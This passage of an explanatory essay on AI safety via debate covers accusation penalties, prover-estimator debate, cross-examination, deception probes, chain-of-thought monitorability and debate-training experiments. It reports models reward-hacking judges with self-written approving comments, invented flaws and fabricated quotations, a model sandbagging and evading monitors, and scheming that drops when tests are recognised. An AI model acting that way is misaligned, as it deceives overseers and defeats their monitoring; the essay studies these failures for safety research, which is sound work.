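| 0 | above 0% | +0.40 | +0.30 |
| 0.5 | above 33% | +0.10 | −0.05 |
| 1 | above 50% | −0.20 | −0.40 |

With no penalty, everyone makes accusations. A penalty of 0.5 deters only the false accusers, and a penalty of 1 deters everyone. Any penalty between about 0.43 and 0.67 would deter false accusations but not true ones. To find that range, however, a developer would have to know how often each kind of accusation succeeds, and those rates change as the debaters improve.

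A debater who could still win risks more by making an accusation. If Alice has a chance *v* of winning without the accusation, it is worth making only if its chance of success is above (*v* + *c*)/(1 + *c*). At *c* = 0.5, she will withhold even a true accusation once *v* passes 10%. The manager would then hear about danger only from debaters who were close to losing.

The penalty also depends on what Alice can prove, not whether she is right. If she is sure that one of Bob's 300 steps is dangerous but can't say which, she can't show the manager anything that a bluffer couldn't. Her chance of success is therefore 30%, the same as the bluffer's, and a penalty of 0.5 keeps her from making the claim.

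Even a well-chosen penalty could undermine itself. If it deters all false accusations, the manager has good reason to believe every accusation she hears. But if she starts upholding them all, false accusations become worthwhile again. The penalty works only if she keeps rejecting 60% of accusations, even though she knows they are probably true.

The penalty's effect also depends on who receives it. If Bob does, the debate stays zero-sum, but he gains by provoking accusations that will fail. For example, he can include a step that looks alarming but is harmless. If nobody receives the penalty, the debate is no longer zero-sum, and Alice and Bob may both do better by making no accusations.

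Demski's later *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* proposes a scoring system with a similar effect. A debater gets 1 point for a reply that seems to defeat the previous argument decisively and 0 for conceding or saying something unconvincing, but loses 2 points if the opponent then defeats the reply. A debater who makes an accusation that looks decisive but is then defeated therefore loses 1 point overall. Making an accusation is worthwhile only if it has a better than even chance of surviving, as with *c* = 1.

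Barnes and Christiano used a finer penalty for probabilities. Suppose that a claim has a 98% chance of being true. If the forecast closer to the outcome wins, a debater who says 99.99% beats one who says 98% in 98 cases out of 100. Under a logarithmic scoring rule, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, the debater who says 98% scores −0.10 on average and the one who says 99.99% scores −0.18. The rules could likewise require Alice to give a probability that Bob is unsafe, instead of just asserting it. But her forecast could be scored only if somebody later found out whether Bob was unsafe.

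### What happened when courts penalised bad filings

American courts have experience with rules of this kind. A 1983 amendment to Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure required lawyers to look into the facts and the law before signing a court filing, and required judges to impose sanctions on those who hadn't. A sanction could include paying the other side's legal fees, so lawyers had a strong reason to accuse their opponents of filing baseless papers. Many did, and judges spent time on disputes about the lawyers' conduct that had little to do with the case, which lawyers called satellite litigation. A request for sanctions was itself a filing under Rule 11, so the accused lawyer could answer it by requesting sanctions for the request.

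A 1993 revision introduced a safe harbour. A lawyer who wants sanctions now has to send the request to the opponent first and wait 21 days before filing it with the court. If the opponent withdraws or corrects the disputed paper in that time, the lawyer can't file the request. The revision also allowed judges to decline to impose sanctions, and directed most fines to the court instead of the accuser. Justice Antonin Scalia objected that lawyers could now file reckless papers without risking a penalty, since they could withdraw them if someone complained.

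In a debate, a safe harbour might mean that Alice first tells Bob privately that she knows his deadline is false. If he withdraws it, they go back to the payroll, and the manager never has to decide whether anyone lied. Bob could fix step 112 in the same way, by switching the log back on. But he can't withdraw his aims, only deny them, which he would do anyway.

Scalia's objection is more serious for AI debaters than for lawyers. A lawyer who keeps filing nonsense and withdrawing it gets a bad reputation with judges and clients. Only its reward shapes a debater's behaviour in training, so if the reward doesn't penalise withdrawn lies, training will favour telling as many lies as possible and withdrawing those that the opponent notices.

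### Replacing accusations with probabilities

Under all these rules, Alice has to show the judge what is wrong. To address the problem of obfuscated arguments, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a protocol in which she only has to say how likely it is that something is wrong. An earlier protocol, from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, avoids the problem by making debaters write out their whole argument, which gives up the main advantage of recursion.

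One debater, the prover, makes a claim and breaks it into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, assigns probabilities to the claims. In an invented payroll example, Bob is the prover and Alice is the estimator.

1. Bob claims that his plan is safe. Alice gives this a probability of 22%.
2. Bob says whether her figure is too low, too high or about right. He chooses "too low" and splits his claim into ten, each saying that a batch of 30 steps is safe.
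3. Alice gives each batch a probability of 86%.
4. The protocol checks whether her new figures fit her old one. If they don't, and Bob named the direction of the error, he gains points at her expense. Ten independent claims at 86% give 22% together, so he gains nothing here.
5. Bob picks one batch and says that 86% is too low. He splits it into single steps, and Alice gives each of them 99.5%, which again fits.
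6. Bob picks one step and says that 99.5% is too low. The manager inspects the step and finds it safe. Alice was off by half a percentage point, so Bob gains 0.005.

Alice has limited Bob to almost nothing without knowing about step 112. Under the older rules, she would have had to choose which batch to examine, and would probably have chosen a harmless one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare the estimator to a code reviewer who can't find the bug but can tell where bugs are likely and ask for tests.

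Unfortunately, Alice could give the same figures even if all 300 steps were safe, and Bob would still gain only 0.005. To win, an honest prover needs a stable argument. An argument is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each smaller claim has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability *ρε* of being wrong. An argument that needs ten claims to all be true has *ρ* = 10. In the earlier example, with 66 favourable papers out of 99, *ρ* is about 4, because about a quarter of the 66 would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. Bob could make his case more stable by relying on several separate tests of the finished system.

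If an honest prover has a stable argument and knows the answers to its parts, the theory guarantees it an average score of at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1), where *d* is the number of levels in the argument. With three levels, that is 1/256 for *ρ* = 4 and 1/10,000 for *ρ* = 10, on a scale where the last round is worth at most 1. Against a dishonest prover, an estimator can keep the average score below roughly that amount multiplied by the share of questions the prover answers correctly. This holds even if the prover's arguments are unstable, so instability can make the protocol reject true claims but doesn't help false ones win. Three additional authors found and corrected a mistake in the original proof's definition of stability, and the revised paper of July 2026 includes their correction.

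The estimator needs more computation than the prover, and the increase is manageable only if each round splits a claim into a few smaller ones. The bound includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of smaller claims in each round. The factor is 512 for three claims and about a billion for the ten in the payroll example.

Barnes admired the technical work but didn't think it should change anyone's mind much about obfuscated arguments. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), *Prover-Estimator Debate*, the forum post that announced the protocol, she wrote that the protocol didn't solve the examples from her original experiments. She understood the stability condition, as it stood in 2025, to exclude any argument in which errors can build up, such as a proof that needs every step. Under the revised definition, such a proof can count as stable, but only if *ρ* is at least the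 number of claims in each split, and the guaranteed score for a long proof is tiny. Irving agreed that the result shouldn't change many minds, and the post leaves open whether most questions have stable arguments.

The protocol improves how debaters can accuse an answer of being unsafe. "One of these steps is dangerous, but I can't tell which" sounded like a bluff in an ordinary debate. Under this protocol, the accuser expresses that claim as a low probability, and Bob has to answer it with better evidence.

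It also leaves less room for manipulative arguments, because the debaters exchange claims and numbers instead of speeches, and the judge rules on a single small claim at the end. But the prover still decides how to split the question and which part to pursue next. Charlie Steiner, commenting under the announcement, asked what happens if people consistently misjudge claims that sound negative. The prover could steer towards those claims, and the estimator would lose points either for disagreeing with the judge or for being inconsistent. Irving acknowledged that such systematic bias can break the method. A prover arguing that a rival's plan is dangerous could exploit the bias by ending on the most alarming claim available.

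The protocol does nothing about unsafe agents. Alice can't usefully split "Bob wants access to the payroll" into claims that the manager can check. Irving also explained that the estimator must know what the prover knows, so he wants them to be similar models, but similar models may well have similar aims. The guarantee against a dishonest prover is also an average over many questions, so a Bob who answers honestly 999,999 times and lies once, about the payroll, would lose almost nothing by lying.

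## Evidence from beyond the debaters' statements

Under most of these rules, the manager can still judge only by what Alice and Bob choose to tell her. To settle a safety accusation, she needs evidence that Alice can't invent and that turns up more often when the accusation is true.

The manager can check some accusations directly. If Alice says that step 112 switches off the audit log, the manager can run Bob's plan on a spare copy of the database and see whether the log stops. She can phone the vendor about the deadline. But such checks won't reveal Bob's aims. For those she needs evidence about the model itself: what happens inside it, what it writes while reasoning, or what it does when it isn't debating. The table lists the options from least to most informative about aims.

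| Evidence | Unsafe answer | Unsafe argument | Unsafe agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial run of the plan | Strong | None | None |
| Questions to copies of the opponent | Some | Strong against shifting claims | None |
| The opponent's internal activity | Little | Can reveal a deliberate lie | Some, if the reading is reliable |
| The opponent's written reasoning | Some | Strong if it is candid | Some, if it is candid |
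| Tests outside the debate | None | Little | Some, if the model doesn't recognise the test |

### Questioning copies that cannot communicate

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues added cross-examination to catch shifts in meaning like the one in their prime-counting debate. The dishonest debater, here called Bob, claims there are five primes up to 10, when there are four. He says three lie between 0 and 5 and two lie between 5 and 10. If his opponent, Alice, disputes the first count, he lists 2, 3 and 5. If she disputes the second, he lists 5 and 7. Each list is defensible alone, and a judge who looks at only one doesn't see that Bob has counted 5 twice.

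Alice could ask what "between" means, but debaters in the physics debates often had too little space to define a term precisely. One argument relied on "the iceberg's displacement", which could refer to the ice alone or to the ice and the air trapped in it. The dishonest debater used whichever meaning helped defend the point under attack.

With cross-examination, Alice can question a copy of Bob from an earlier point in the debate.

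1. Before choosing which count to dispute, she asks the copy to write "between 5 and 10" in symbols.
2. The copy can't communicate with the current Bob and doesn't know which count she will attack. It answers that the number must be greater than 5 and at most 10.
3. The only prime in that range is 7, so Alice disputes the second count and quotes the answer to the judge.

If the copy had included 5 in both ranges, she would have accepted both counts and disputed that they add up to the number of primes up to 10. If several copies gave different answers, she could show the judge the contradiction. The judge doesn't see the questioning, so it takes up the judge's time only when a debater quotes from it. In the idealised theory, the questioning extends what debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, because it holds Bob to details that are too long for the judge to read. NEXP includes problems whose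 solutions are exponentially long.

Prover-estimator debate lacks this check. The UK AI Security Institute notes in a forum post on debate-based safety cases that a debater could define a term differently in different parts of an argument, and that judges who see only the last part might not notice. The institute hopes that later protocols can combine the two methods.

Cross-examination might expose Bob's invented deadline. If he made it up halfway through the debate, a copy of him from before that speech may give another date. If he planned the lie from the start, every copy will say 1 March, and the manager still has to phone the vendor. Cross-examination works much less well for finding out a debater's aims. Suppose Alice asks ten copies whether they want access to the payroll, and all ten say no. Copies with good aims would say no because it is true, and copies with bad aims would share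 Bob's reason to lie, so their consistent answers don't show which aims they have.

The procedure can also reward baseless challenges. Since nobody can copy a person, the researchers suggested teams of two for their human experiments, with one partner out of the room. If Alice suspects that Bob has changed what he means by a term, Bob and his absent partner each define it, with the partner working from Bob's earlier notes. Alice's partner then guesses who wrote which definition, and a correct guess wins the debate for Alice's team. A commenter pointed out that blind guessing succeeds half the time, so any team with less than a 50% chance of winning should challenge immediately. The same incentive leads to false safety accusations. Allowing only one challenge per debate wouldn't help, because a dishonest team could use it up early.

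Another commenter considered the even odds a fatal flaw, since a baseless challenge should have only a tiny chance of success. The commenter proposed asking Bob and his absent partner the same yes-or-no question, with Alice winning if they disagree, but noted that Alice could still ask something so obscure that two honest partners would probably answer differently. If honest partners disagreed on such questions 10% of the time, a debater allowed five of them would win 41% of debates without finding a lie. Someone replied that the partners might agree always to say yes, and that the organisers could counter this by reversing the question at random for one of them.

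Barnes, Christiano and colleagues also worried that training might never converge, because they thought the game created by cross-examination had no equilibrium. Cross-examination gives a debater reason to be unpredictable to the copy it is debating while coordinating with the copies that answer for it.

### Discovering a lie without being able to refute it

The argument for cross-examination assumes that Alice knows how Bob's copies will answer, because she is a copy of the same model. A commenter objected that identical models can know different things if each spends its effort on its own side of the case. The reply was that the debaters would share activations (the numbers a model computes while processing a particular text) as well as weights (the numbers fixed by training).

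In 2018, Irving and colleagues suggested that each debater could receive the other's activations from earlier steps, unlike chess players, who see the same board but not each other's thoughts. The two debaters would then become one agent competing against itself. Training would treat the received activations as fixed, so that a debater wouldn't learn to adjust its own thoughts to steer its opponent. Irving and colleagues expected sharing to make intentional lies "trivial to discover if not to refute".

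Alice may discover a lie without being able to refute it, because she receives Bob's activations and the manager doesn't. Suppose the activations make it obvious to Alice that Bob invented the deadline. She tells the manager, and Bob denies that they show this. The manager could look at the activations herself, but there may be billions of numbers and she doesn't know how to read them. The discovery helps Alice only because she now knows which of Bob's claims to attack. That may be enough in this case, since the vendor can confirm whether the deadline is real.

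If Alice discovers that Bob wants access to the payroll, no vendor can confirm it. Shared activations give Alice much better grounds for her accusation, but the manager still has to decide whether to believe her or Bob.

### Letting a debater inspect its opponent

The manager would need a way to turn activations into something she can understand. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a version of debate that gives the debaters transparency tools, which interpret what happens inside a neural network. Alice can inspect Bob as he was at any earlier point in the debate, cross-examine that earlier Bob about what she finds, and win by presenting evidence of "problematic cognition". Under these rules, an accusation about Bob's aims can win the debate if Alice supports it with evidence.

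Hubinger had two doubts about whether this would work. In his version, the second debater has to defend the second most likely answer, so it must make arguments that it doesn't believe, and a tool that detects deception would flag it every time. Hubinger was unsure what condition would rule out a model that deceives its developers but allow one that deceives because its role requires it. He considered requiring debaters to care only about the current debate, but thought this might be hard to enforce. The problem is smaller in the original game of Irving and colleagues, where both debaters may give the same answer and neither has to lie.

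He also didn't see where the training signal would come from. Alice would have to learn how to inspect another model, what to look for, and that inspecting it can win debates. To give her practice at catching deception, developers would apparently have to produce deceptive models, which they are trying to avoid.

Somebody also has to check the tool's output. If Alice runs the tool and explains the result, the manager has to trust Alice again. She can mislead the manager without falsifying anything. Suppose the tool wrongly flags 5% of honest statements, independently of one another, and Bob has made 40 statements, all honest. There is an 87% chance that the tool flags at least one of them, and Alice can show the manager only a flagged statement.

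She can also give a misleading explanation of a correct reading. If the tool finds that Bob was processing something related to fraud, she can say he was planning fraud, when he may have been thinking about it only because she had just accused him of it. Bob can offer the innocent explanation, but then they are debating how to read a neural network, which the manager is even less able to judge than a database plan.

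A developer could avoid the selective reporting by running the tool itself, on the same statements in every debate, and giving the manager all the readings along with the tool's error rates. The debaters could still dispute what a reading means, but they would be arguing about a fixed set of readings.

### How reliable deception probes are

The main candidate for such a tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. The linear probes in *Telling FIBS* (2026), which is about detecting sabotage and deception that a model doesn't put into words, compute a score at one layer of the network:

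*s* = *w* · *h* / *κ* + *b*

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of weights, one for each activation, *κ* is a fixed scale and *b* is an offset. The researchers fit *w* and *b* to transcripts labelled true or false, so that falsehoods get positive scores, without changing the language model. They do this at six layers, from 30% to 90% of the way through the model.

In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes could tell deceptive arguments from non-deceptive ones, a task close to debate. The arguments came from Llama and Qwen models with 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. The probes did no better than chance on the smallest models, but they were right 70–80% of the time on models above 7 billion parameters and more than 90% of the time on versions trained for reasoning.

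That is impressive, but it isn't enough to conclude that Bob is deceptive. If 100 of 1,000 debaters are deceptive and a probe is right about 90% of the deceptive ones and 90% of the honest ones, it flags 90 of each, so only half of the debaters it flags are deceptive. At 75% accuracy, only a quarter of those it flags are deceptive.

Researchers often report a different measure, the AUROC, which is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen deceptive example higher than a randomly chosen honest one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites an earlier result of 0.96–0.999 for probes trained on honest and deceptive instructions and tested on new cases of strategic deception. But it also cites a study of four models after reinforcement learning that did not target the probes. In that study, probes averaged 0.376 outside the domain they were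 trained on, which is worse than chance.

Debate also trains models with reinforcement learning, so the second result is more worrying for an accusation against Bob. *The Truth Was Never Gone* argues that the information was still in the activations and that the probes had learned the wrong thing. When a model always answers truthfully, what is true and what it is about to say are the same, and a probe trained only on such examples can't tell them apart. In the paper's experiments, probes trained on a mixture of truthful and deceptive contexts reached an AUROC of 1.000 at the final layer, while probes trained only on compliant contexts scored near zero. The probes trained on the mixture worked even on a model that had been trained with rewards to answer falsely.

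This is encouraging, but it again raises Hubinger's question about training examples, because fitting the better probe requires cases in which the model is known to have deceived. Developers can get these by rewarding a model for deception on questions with known answers, though a probe built this way may not detect a debater that has learned to deceive about something else.

Even a working probe may not detect what the accuser says it does. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found that one type of probe detected whether a model was operating under deceptive instructions, not whether it had deceived anyone. The paper suggests that such probes could monitor intent, since they can flag a model even when its output is correct. In Hubinger's version of debate, such a probe would flag Bob because of the side he had to defend. The paper also found that probes trained only on neutral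 examples failed after trivial changes to the text, but that adding examples in four writing styles made them work on styles they hadn't seen.

If Bob loses a debate whenever the probe flags him, training rewards him for keeping the probe's score low. He can do this by being honest or by lying in a way the probe misses. *The Truth Was Never Gone* cites earlier work by Gupta and Jenner, which found that monitors scoring individual tokens were highly vulnerable to evasion, while probes that combine information from a whole passage remained robust. So training against a probe doesn't always teach concealment, but a developer would have to show that it hadn't for this probe and this model.

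The developer could instead keep the probe out of the reward, test the model after training, and start again if it fails. Suppose that one training run in ten produces a model with bad aims, and that the test catches 80% of those models and wrongly rejects 5% of the others. Then only about 2% of the models that pass have bad aims. Hubinger credits the interpretability researcher Chris Olah with comparing this kind of check to a "mulligan", a second attempt at a golf shot. But Hubinger doubted that it would catch a deceptive model actively trying to trick the tools. He thought that the checks would probably have to be part of training, so that deception never arose. Using the probe this way gives the developer a chance to prevent deception, but it makes the probe's results less reliable as evidence about the model.

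### Reading the model's reasoning

Many current models write out a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning that comes before the answer. It is the easiest evidence about intentions for the manager to use, because she can read it without a probe or an expert. Bob's might contain, for example, "the vendor hasn't announced a date, but 1 March would rule out her plan."

The chain of thought is becoming less dependable as evidence, however. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought and less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's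 internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks they had assigned.

These conditions matter because a model that can hide its reasoning when instructed may not do so on its own. OpenAI says its findings on evasion come largely from such adversarial tests. It saw no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text, and thinks the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. But the decline appears in the system card as well as the overview. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the card as saying that OpenAI's standard evaluations found less incriminating information in Astra's chain of thought than in earlier models', and The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes it as calling the decrease "substantial".

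OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Astra may well have behaved better, but to the extent that the flags depended on the chain of thought, a model that put fewer incriminating statements there would also receive fewer flags.

A clean chain of thought reassures the manager less if unsafe debaters rarely incriminate themselves. In an invented example, she again starts with a 10% suspicion of Bob, and safe debaters never write anything incriminating. If unsafe debaters incriminate themselves 60% of the time, a clean chain of thought lowers her suspicion to 4.3%. If they do so only 20% of the time, it lowers her suspicion only to 8.2%. An incriminating passage would still prove that Bob is unsafe, but she would seldom see one. Letting Alice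 win by quoting such passages would make them even rarer, because training would then penalise Bob for writing them.

Future models may do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes safety experts' alarm at Astra's looped design, which repeatedly passes information through the same layers of the network. They were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies extending the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable. OpenAI says its results show the need for ways to audit alignment that don't rely on the chain of thought.

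### Testing the model outside the debate

One way to get such evidence is to watch what Bob does. A developer could give the model a mock payroll system with the log switched off and see whether it redirects any salaries. The test would record Bob's behaviour, so the result wouldn't depend on either debater's account of his character.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, published a study of "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers didn't intend. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment* reports that training models such as OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to reason about explicit rules before acting reduced their rate of deceptive behaviour from around 13% to 0.4%. But the models often recognised in their reasoning that they were being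 tested, and the researchers showed that this recognition lowered the rate of scheming. Some of the improvement may therefore have occurred because the models recognised the test.

In the worst case, a low rate of scheming in tests could provide almost no evidence about a model's behaviour outside them. A model might scheme 13% of the time when it thinks nobody is testing it and never when it suspects a test. If it recognises 97% of tests, it will scheme in 0.4% of them, although its behaviour outside tests hasn't changed. The study didn't find anything this extreme, but the measured rate alone can't rule it out. The researchers noticed the problem because the models wrote about being tested, so a less readable chain of thought would also make behavioural tests harder to interpret.

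A model can easily recognise a debate as a test because it knows that a judge is reading every speech. The mock payroll could be more convincing, especially if the developer built it from records of real work. But even a perfect test would not help the judge decide which debater should win, because Alice and Bob are copies of one model. It would only help the company decide whether to trust that model with its payroll.

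### Settling the agent's safety elsewhere

This suggests moving the question of aims from the judge to the developer. The safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues shows how a developer might handle it. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Here the use is AI research inside an AI company. An agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps twelve hours, doing what would take a person one or two weeks, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. The main danger Buhl and colleagues consider is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking results.

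The argument starts from the claim that training has brought the model close to the best possible play in the debate game. Diminishing returns from further training are some evidence for this, but they would also appear if the model was deliberately avoiding certain strategies to keep training from reinforcing them. The developer therefore needs a guarantee, which doesn't yet exist, that the model isn't passing up large rewards. Buhl and colleagues call this an exploration guarantee. They suggest training one debater further against a fixed opponent. They also suggest sampling many answers from a trusted model and picking the best, which gives a minimum for what further exploration should achieve.

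The developer must next show that a model playing this well is nearly always correct. Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary procedure in which a judge considers every possible argument. Debate has to give nearly the same answers as that procedure, and the procedure's answers have to be true. Random errors by judges should average out over training, but shared biases won't. The judges would mostly be AI simulations of people, so the developer must also argue that the simulations don't misrepresent human judgement.

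The model must then stay this accurate once deployed. A model that was only pretending to be aligned might change its behaviour when training ended, so in the sketch, training continues throughout deployment. The developer uses debates to assess every answer and action and regularly retrains the model on the results, so the deployed model has the same incentives as it did in training.

Finally, the mistakes that remain must not add up to a disaster. Buhl and colleagues treat each one as though a highly competent schemer had chosen it, so their argument doesn't require knowing the agent's aims, but it does require low stakes. They use Christiano's definition of low stakes, under which *ρk* must be small compared with everything at stake, where *ρ* is the most harm one bad decision can do and *k* is the number of decisions before the next retraining.

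As an invented example, suppose a research project involves 200 actions, 1% of the agent's actions are bad, and sabotage takes ten bad actions. If mistakes occur independently, the chance of ten in one project is about 1 in 25,000. But a scheming agent wouldn't spread its mistakes at random. Over a hundred projects, the same error rate allows 200 bad actions, and the agent could save ten of them for one project. The sketch therefore calls for resetting the data centre between projects and running repeated debates about each finished paper, accepting the paper only if it passes every time. Buhl and colleagues recognise that the agent might interfere with the reset, and that separate runs might coordinate without communicating because they come from the same system.

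The payroll migration isn't low-stakes in this sense. Bob needs only one bad step to do harm, so an error rate of one in a thousand doesn't make the migration safe if the error is step 112. The company could lower the stakes by keeping a separate log and holding every payment for a day while someone checks the account numbers. The migration would then be safer whatever Bob wanted, and the manager could ignore Alice's claims about his aims and compare the plans.

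One commenter on the version that UK AISI posted on the forum argued that the exploration guarantee contains most of the original problem. A model might know a password that developers could easily check but that training would never find by trial and error. Guaranteeing that the model would reveal such a secret is nearly the same as guaranteeing that it is trying to help. This is a strong objection to a guarantee that covers every possible secret, though the commenter thought developers could probably handle particular cases at particular levels of ability.

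Another commenter found it hard to believe that two superhuman debaters would end up explaining subtle truths to the judge, and expected a "manipulation tug-of-war". The commenter also expected the debaters, perhaps colluding with the simulated judge, to talk someone into letting them out. The authors replied that they were unsure whether honesty would win and wanted to see it tested on models that debate better. They thought recursive debate would help because a single inconsistency or manipulative move can lose the debate, whereas in an ordinary debate a speaker can hide it among many claims. They called the low-stakes argument the weakest part of the sketch, since the agent might persuade people to abandon the precautions the argument relies on.

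Manipulation that uses only true statements is harder to handle. UK AISI accepts that debating whether a paper contains untrue claims may miss a paper that is accurate but subtly misleading. Debating each action while the agent prepares the paper should reduce the risk, and the institute was working on methods for catching choices that are harmful only in combination.

A third critic worried that debaters could push human judges into unfamiliar situations, where their judgement fails. Irving replied that he and his colleagues were looking for protocols that report uncertainty when a debate moves too far from the questions people usually get right. He acknowledged that if too many important questions fall outside that range, the method won't be competitive. A later reply in the exchange called this a "capability cap", because the AI systems might know the right answer while their developers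 had no safe way to use it.

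## What experiments show about judges and misleading debaters

Most experiments on AI debate test whether a judge picks the right answer when one debater argues for a wrong one. In some, the researchers assign the wrong answer. In others, a model tries to solve a problem and sometimes fails, and a second model attacks its solution. The judge never rules on whether a debater is unsafe in the 2026 experiments by Kenton, Carro, Elasky and their colleagues, or in the earlier ones they build on. These experiments are still informative about safety accusations, because they show what debaters learn to say when only the verdict counts and how judges respond to charges they can't easily check.

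### Training debaters against a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues tested debate as a training method, the use Irving and colleagues intended. Their debater was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed while the debater learned. Working alone, the judge solved about two thirds of the mathematics problems. The debater started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

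The problems had known answers, which the researchers kept out of the debate training and used only to find out when the judge was wrong. They measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if the verdicts always match the truth and about 0 if they are unrelated to it. This is more informative than the share of correct verdicts. If three quarters of Alice's answers are right, a judge that approves everything is right 75% of the time, but its coefficient counts as 0 because it approves right and wrong answers alike. Kenton and colleagues treated a fall in the coefficient during training as reward hacking.

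For comparison, they trained Alice without an opponent. Her reward kept rising, but her accuracy peaked early and then fell as the judge became less reliable. She had learned to add comments to her solutions, written as if by the judge or Bob, that approved her work. These comments appeared in about 90% of her solutions when training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

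In one example, a boss puts nine numbered letters on top of a secretary's pile during the day, and the secretary types from the top whenever there is time. The secretary has typed letter 8 before lunch, and Alice had to count the possible orders for the afternoon's typing. She answered 128 because she assumed that letter 9 would always be typed first after lunch. The right answer is 704, since the secretary may have typed letter 9 already, or it may arrive later in the afternoon. This version of the training had no Bob, so Alice wrote his lines, including "Bob can't find flaws." The judge ruled in her favour.

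Alice stopped doing this when a real Bob criticised her. The judge stayed reliable for much longer, and Alice's accuracy held near its peak instead of collapsing. Her peak accuracy on new problems was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without an opponent. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without an opponent and training on the correct answers.

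Two percentage points is a small gain, and Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important. A developer who doesn't know the answers can't see when accuracy has peaked, so a method that gets worse with further training is dangerous to use. The researchers' evidence comes from three training runs without an opponent and four with one. The debate runs also used a quarter of the learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. Slower learning might also delay hacking, so these settings could explain some of the stability.

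### What the critic learned to say

Bob also learned to hack the judge. In preliminary runs, his critiques had no length limit and grew much longer, and he won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues explain in their post about the work that Alice's accuracy then collapsed. They got their main results only after limiting his critiques to between 50 and 150 words. Even then, Bob wrote in bold type and capitals and demanded that the judge reject Alice's solution, claiming it had a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw. Kenton and colleagues expect a critic to hack the judge unless the developer restricts it. But a critic limited to 150 words may not have room to explain a subtle error.

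Bob began to rely mainly on bluffs when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than fifty words. He made up quotations from Alice's solution and falsely claimed that she had misread the problem, and the judge often believed him.

Giving Alice a chance to reply helped. With this extra turn, training under the weakened judge made her almost as accurate as training under the normal judge did without it. But she also started using bold type and capitals in her replies, and she began to accuse Bob.

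In a published example, Alice correctly solves a problem about two numbers *x* and *y* with *x*^*y* = *y*^*x*. Bob has found no error, so he vaguely urges the judge to check one of her derivatives closely. Alice replies that he "misrepresents my argument", restates the derivative and calls his criticism baseless. In a short explanation, the judge goes through her calculation, finds no valid challenge to it and gives her the win.

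"Bob misrepresents my argument" is a meta-level claim that mildly accuses Bob of making an unsafe argument. The model learned to make such claims without being asked to. They did little harm here because the judge was told to decide only whether Alice's original answer was right, and could check the mathematics.

Another of their results suggests that a debater could quickly learn to make accusations during training. When they repeated the experiment with a fifth of the training problems, Alice's mathematical skill carried over to new problems much less well, but her skill at convincing the judge declined far less. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge makes similar mistakes on every question, whereas mathematical skills are more specific to the problem. A safety accusation would be an extreme case, because a debater can make it without knowing anything about the question, so one that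 works on this judge once may work on every question.

True criticism was harder to learn. In a separate experiment, the researchers held Alice fixed and used the known answers to train Bob. He learned to judge her answers reasonably well when rewarded for saying correctly whether they were right, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. So a critic can identify a wrong answer and still have trouble persuading the judge. Kenton and colleagues don't know why, but suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or too inconsistent for Bob to learn from.

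### Debaters with instructions to deceive

To test safety accusations, researchers need some debaters they know are unsafe. Kenton and colleagues came close when they instructed debaters to deceive the judge. Their deceptive Alice had to solve the problem privately, hide one subtle mistake in her written solution and end with a wrong answer. Their deceptive Bob had to defend wrong solutions and invent flaws in correct ones.

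At first Alice obeyed, though she sometimes gave herself away with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Later in training she ignored the instruction, solved the problems properly and reached about the same peak accuracy as an Alice who was not given it. The researchers attribute this to correct solutions being an easier way to win than defending wrong answers. Alice also came to ignore the instruction when she had no opponent, but the judge again stayed reliable for longer when she had one.

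Bob continued to make up arithmetic errors and bluff throughout training, and the weakened judge kept believing him. Alice's accuracy still improved about as much as it did against an ordinary Bob.

This is good news for a developer who only wants Alice's answers, but it is weaker evidence about unsafe agents. Kenton and colleagues call the test relatively mild, because an instruction in a prompt is easier to override than an aim that a model acquired in training, and they left the harder test for later. The deception also made Alice's answer wrong, so rewarding right answers removed it. But if Bob wants access to the payroll, he can propose the better plan and keep that aim. The experiment also doesn't show whether the judge could tell which debaters had secret instructions, because nobody asked it.

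### Judges who check and judges who take the critic's word

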